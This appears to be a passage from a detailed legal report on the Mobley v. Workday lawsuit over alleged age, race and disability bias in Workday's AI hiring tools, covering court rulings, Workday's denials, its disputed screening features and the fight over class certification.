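In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, and a federal sex-discrimination claim. He also asked to bring California law back into the case with new claims based on race, sex and age. Judge Lin allowed the additions, but in March 2026 she dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs had not tied them to the state. They then alleged in an amended complaint that Workday designs and controls the tools from its California headquarters.

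Workday objected that this would extend California law to people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin rejected the objection on 22 June 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She reasoned that applying California law to wrongful conduct in California is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives. She also held that Workday is directly responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf, so these claims do not depend on proving that its customers are liable. The aiding-and-abetting claim had failed at that step.

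In the same ruling, Judge Lin let Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, continue with a disability claim that she had dismissed in March for lack of facts. Hughes now alleges that the tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Workday objected that the court had not given permission for this new theory, but Maatman and colleagues report that the judge found it within the permission she had given. She dismissed Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because nobody had asked to add it. For a similar reason, she removed a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff.

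Workday is now contesting whether the plaintiffs can sue as groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its filings of 10 November 2026 on this question. The table shows where each claim stood at that point.

| Claim | What Judge Lin did |
|---|---|
| Race, disparate impact (Title VII) | Let Mobley's claim proceed in July 2024; dismissed Rowe's in June 2026 |
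| Age, disparate impact (ADEA) | Let it proceed in July 2024; confirmed in March 2026 that applicants can bring it; refused an early appeal in July 2026 |
| Disability, disparate impact (ADA) | Let Mobley's claim proceed in July 2024 and Hughes's in June 2026 |
| Race and age, intentional (Title VII, ADEA, Section 1981) | Dismissed them in July 2024; Mobley may ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerges |
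| Any federal claim against Workday as an employment agency | Dismissed for good in July 2024 |
| Aiding and abetting (California) | Dismissed in July 2024; Mobley did not refile |
| Sex (Title VII) | Allowed the plaintiffs to add it after November 2025; still in the case |
| Race, sex and age (California) | Dismissed in March 2026; let the amended versions proceed in June 2026 |

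## What Workday has said in reply

Workday has denied Mobley's allegations since the week he sued. Its first denials were short and general, but by 2025 it was making specific claims about how its software works. In November 2026 it argued that nobody can show the software scored most of the people who have joined the age claim.

### From "without merit" to "false"

In February 2023 a Workday spokesperson told TechTarget, "This lawsuit is without merit." In an emailed statement, the company added that it uses a "risk-based review process" to limit unintended consequences and carries out extensive legal reviews. These reviews concern how Workday develops software in general, and the statement did not discuss Mobley's applications.

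Workday responded more fully to the amended complaint in March 2024, arguing that its customers configure the software and use it to screen applicants, according to Thibodeau's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*. It said it had "no ability to force a customer to make decisions". When Judge Lin let part of the case proceed that July, Workday predicted that the remaining allegations would be "easily refuted", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

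On 2 August 2024 Workday filed its answer, the formal document in which a defendant admits or denies the allegations. Workday denied them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. An answer does not need supporting evidence, so this one established only what the two sides disagree about.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Workday called this a preliminary, procedural ruling based on allegations rather than evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit Claiming Its AI Shuts Out Black, Disabled*. That was fair, since Mobley had to clear only what Bloomberg Law called a "low bar". In July Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's listed qualifications with the employer's requirements and that customers make the decisions.

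Workday's broadest public denial is in *Trust by Design*, a page on its website that covers the case up to January 2026. The page calls the claims "false", which denies the facts, whereas "without merit" could mean only that the suit fails in law. It also says that there is "no evidence" that Workday's AI harms protected groups, and that the court had dismissed all claims of intentional discrimination. The court did dismiss those claims, but Mobley may still ask to restore them.

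Workday denied the allegations again in an email to HR Dive after the March 2026 ruling that job applicants can bring the age claim. After the June ruling on California law, it told ITPro that it tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups".

### The group claims and the three features

More than 15,000 people aged 40 and over joined the age collective by the 7 March 2026 deadline, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). In July 2025, Judge Lin had expanded the collective to include applicants whom employers assessed with HiredScore. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported Workday's objection that it acquired HiredScore only in 2024, after Mobley sued. Workday also called HiredScore a "separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform",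 according to People Matters. Judge Lin left those differences for a later stage, when Workday could ask her to break up the collective.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked the judge to certify a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. A class action can cover people who have never signed up. On 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to decertify the age collective. Workday objects that the proposed classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" for jobs at hundreds of employers over six years.

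Workday's brief names three features that the plaintiffs challenge:

| Feature | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting | Workday Recruiting |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application matches the job requisition | HiredScore |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants to recruiters for open jobs | HiredScore |

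According to Judge Lin's May 2025 order, Candidate Skills Match gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The order also discussed the Workday Assessment Connector, the link to pymetrics-style tests that featured in Mobley's amended complaint, but the connector is not one of the three features in the November brief.

Workday argues that these features are too different to judge in one trial. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. For example, a hospital might use Candidate Skills Match to sort applications from nurses, while a bank uses Fetch to find former applicants for a teller's job. Evidence that the hospital's labels disadvantaged older nurses would reveal little about the bank. Fetch could also cause a different kind of harm, because a person it overlooks misses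 a job suggestion and may not have applied for that job.

Mobley anticipated part of this argument in the amended complaint, writing that he was challenging the tools themselves and that small variations between customers were "of no consequence". In their September motion, the plaintiffs allege a shared method in which Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to train its AI to recognise desirable applicants. Workday disputes this. The training data and design documents for each feature could show who is right. If all three features were trained on data about existing staff, the plaintiffs would have a common practice to challenge, but they would still need to show that it hurt the groups they represent.

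### Who rejects the applicant?

Workday says its AI does not make hiring decisions or automatically reject candidates. In its November brief, it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. Workday's denial matters because Judge Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated decisions to Workday.

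In his amended complaint, Mobley quotes Workday's website as advertising that it can shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning a candidate can mean rejecting one, so he treats this as evidence that the software rejects candidates, which Workday now denies. He also cites a rejection from Unum that came 55 minutes after he applied in the middle of the night.

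The advertisement and the denial could both be true, because Workday's denial concerns its AI and the advertising line Mobley quotes does not mention AI. An employer's knock-out question could also produce an instant rejection, and the employer would have made that decision in advance.

Workday's claim of human control is harder to defend when its software ranks applicants. A recruiter may have full control of the process, but if they open only the applications labelled "strong", the label still determines whose résumé gets read. The records of each application could show how often this happens, including which label the recruiter saw, whether anyone opened the résumé, and whether a person or an automatic rule changed the application's status. Workday's claim would be stronger if Unum's recruiters regularly interviewed people labelled "low", and much weaker if they almost never opened those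 applications.

Workday's defence is awkward for its customers because it leaves them responsible for the rejections. Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer whom Thibodeau interviewed, expected employers to end up liable and advised them to seek contracts in which the vendor covers such claims. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from using an automated tool's involvement as a defence to discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

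### What the tools look at

Workday told Fortune that its AI features "look only at the qualifications listed in a candidate's job application" and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics".

Mobley's argument about proxies could still apply, because his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, is itself a listed qualification. A model could lower his score because of the degree even if nobody had trained the model to identify race.

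But if Candidate Skills Match compares only the skills it extracts from the two documents, the name of a college or the year of a degree might never affect the label. That would be a good answer to the proxy theory, at least for this feature, but it would not rule out disparate impact. Suppose an employer's posting names a recent accounting program, and older applicants more often list the one it replaced. They could get more "low" labels even though the software ignores age, and the dispute would then be about whether the requirement was justified.

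To find out whether proxies matter, someone could run thousands of résumés through each feature twice, changing only Morehouse to a comparable college or 1995 to 2015, and compare the results. Workday says it tests for bias, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that it does not have to hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

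The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by citing its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because merely mentioning outside the case that the tests exist does not waive it. Workday can therefore legally keep telling reporters that it tests its tools while withholding the results, but withholding them makes the public assurance hard to believe.

Workday also cites outside assessments by Schellman and Coalfire of how it manages AI, including certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These assessments are relevant to how carefully the company manages risk, but they do not include pass rates for applicants over and under 40.

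### 112 employers and nearly 500

In November Workday used the plaintiffs' own declarations to argue that its features did not cause their refusals. The declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the challenged features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the outcomes were the same in both groups, rejection or silence. If so, something else may be responsible. Judge Lin had pointed out in January 2024 that Mobley offered no comparison with employers that did not use Workday, and Workday's comparison is similar to the one she described.

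By Workday's count, fewer than one in five of these employers had turned on any of the three features, which undercuts Mobley's broadest claim, that Workday's algorithms screened everyone who applied through its platform. The dates also weaken the claim, because eleven of the twelve rejections Mobley describes in the amended complaint came before 2024, when Workday acquired HiredScore. Some of those employers may have bought HiredScore's products separately, but of the three features, only Candidate Skills Match could have been Workday's at the time.

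The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the features have no effect, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. Applications that all ended in "rejection or silence" could still have had very different chances of success.

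Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An older applicant who applied once to each of 112 employers would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting no interviews without the feature, and about a 32 per cent chance with it. Getting no interviews would be unsurprising in either case, even though the feature had halved the applicant's chance of each interview. The declarations also do not compare older applicants with younger ones, which is necessary for the age claim.

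Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not made that comparison either. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is the most serious of the November arguments on the age claim, which rests entirely on disparate impact. Without ages, nobody can work out whether applicants over 40 got worse labels or fewer interviews.

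Part of the reason is that Workday's customers own the applicant data. Beeler refused to make Workday produce it because the company has no right to obtain it from them on demand. She relied on Workday's standard contract, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Maatman and colleagues report that the plaintiffs have also subpoenaed third parties, some of which replied that Workday should supply the data. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on the problem.

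Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports and federal contractor records because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. EEO-1 reports count employees by race and sex, so they cannot supply the missing data on age. Graduation years might, though only roughly, if the plaintiffs can get them from employers along with each applicant's scores and outcomes. Beeler noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

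### Whether the software scored them

The age-discrimination collective is open only to people whose applications Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues in its motion to decertify that there is "no evidence" the features did this to most of those who joined, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to the company. This argument could defeat the group claim even if the features are biased, because people whose applications were never assessed by the features would have no complaint against them.

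Mobley has maintained that everyone who applied through the platform was screened the same way. When he asked for the collective in February 2025, he proposed including people aged 40 and over who had applied since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's. Applicants have no obvious way to know whether they fit that description, since a refusal does not usually come with a score. The figure of 356 million applications does not help identify who does, because it includes every application employers received through Workday Recruiting, whether or not any AI feature was on.

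Records from Workday and its customers could largely settle this if they show which employers had each feature on, for which jobs and on what dates. The plaintiffs could then match those records to each member's applications. Some of this work should already be done, because in July 2025 Judge Lin required Workday to identify the customers using HiredScore's AI features.

Workday had earlier warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people and that identifying them would be difficult. Judge Lin replied that the difficulties "do not appear insurmountable", People Matters reported. Workday now objects instead that few people can prove they qualify.

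On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin is due to hear the plaintiffs' request for class certification and Workday's motion to decertify the age collective. Mills reports that if she decertifies it, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims without prejudice, which would leave them free to sue individually. Few are likely to think it worth suing over jobs they might not have been offered anyway.
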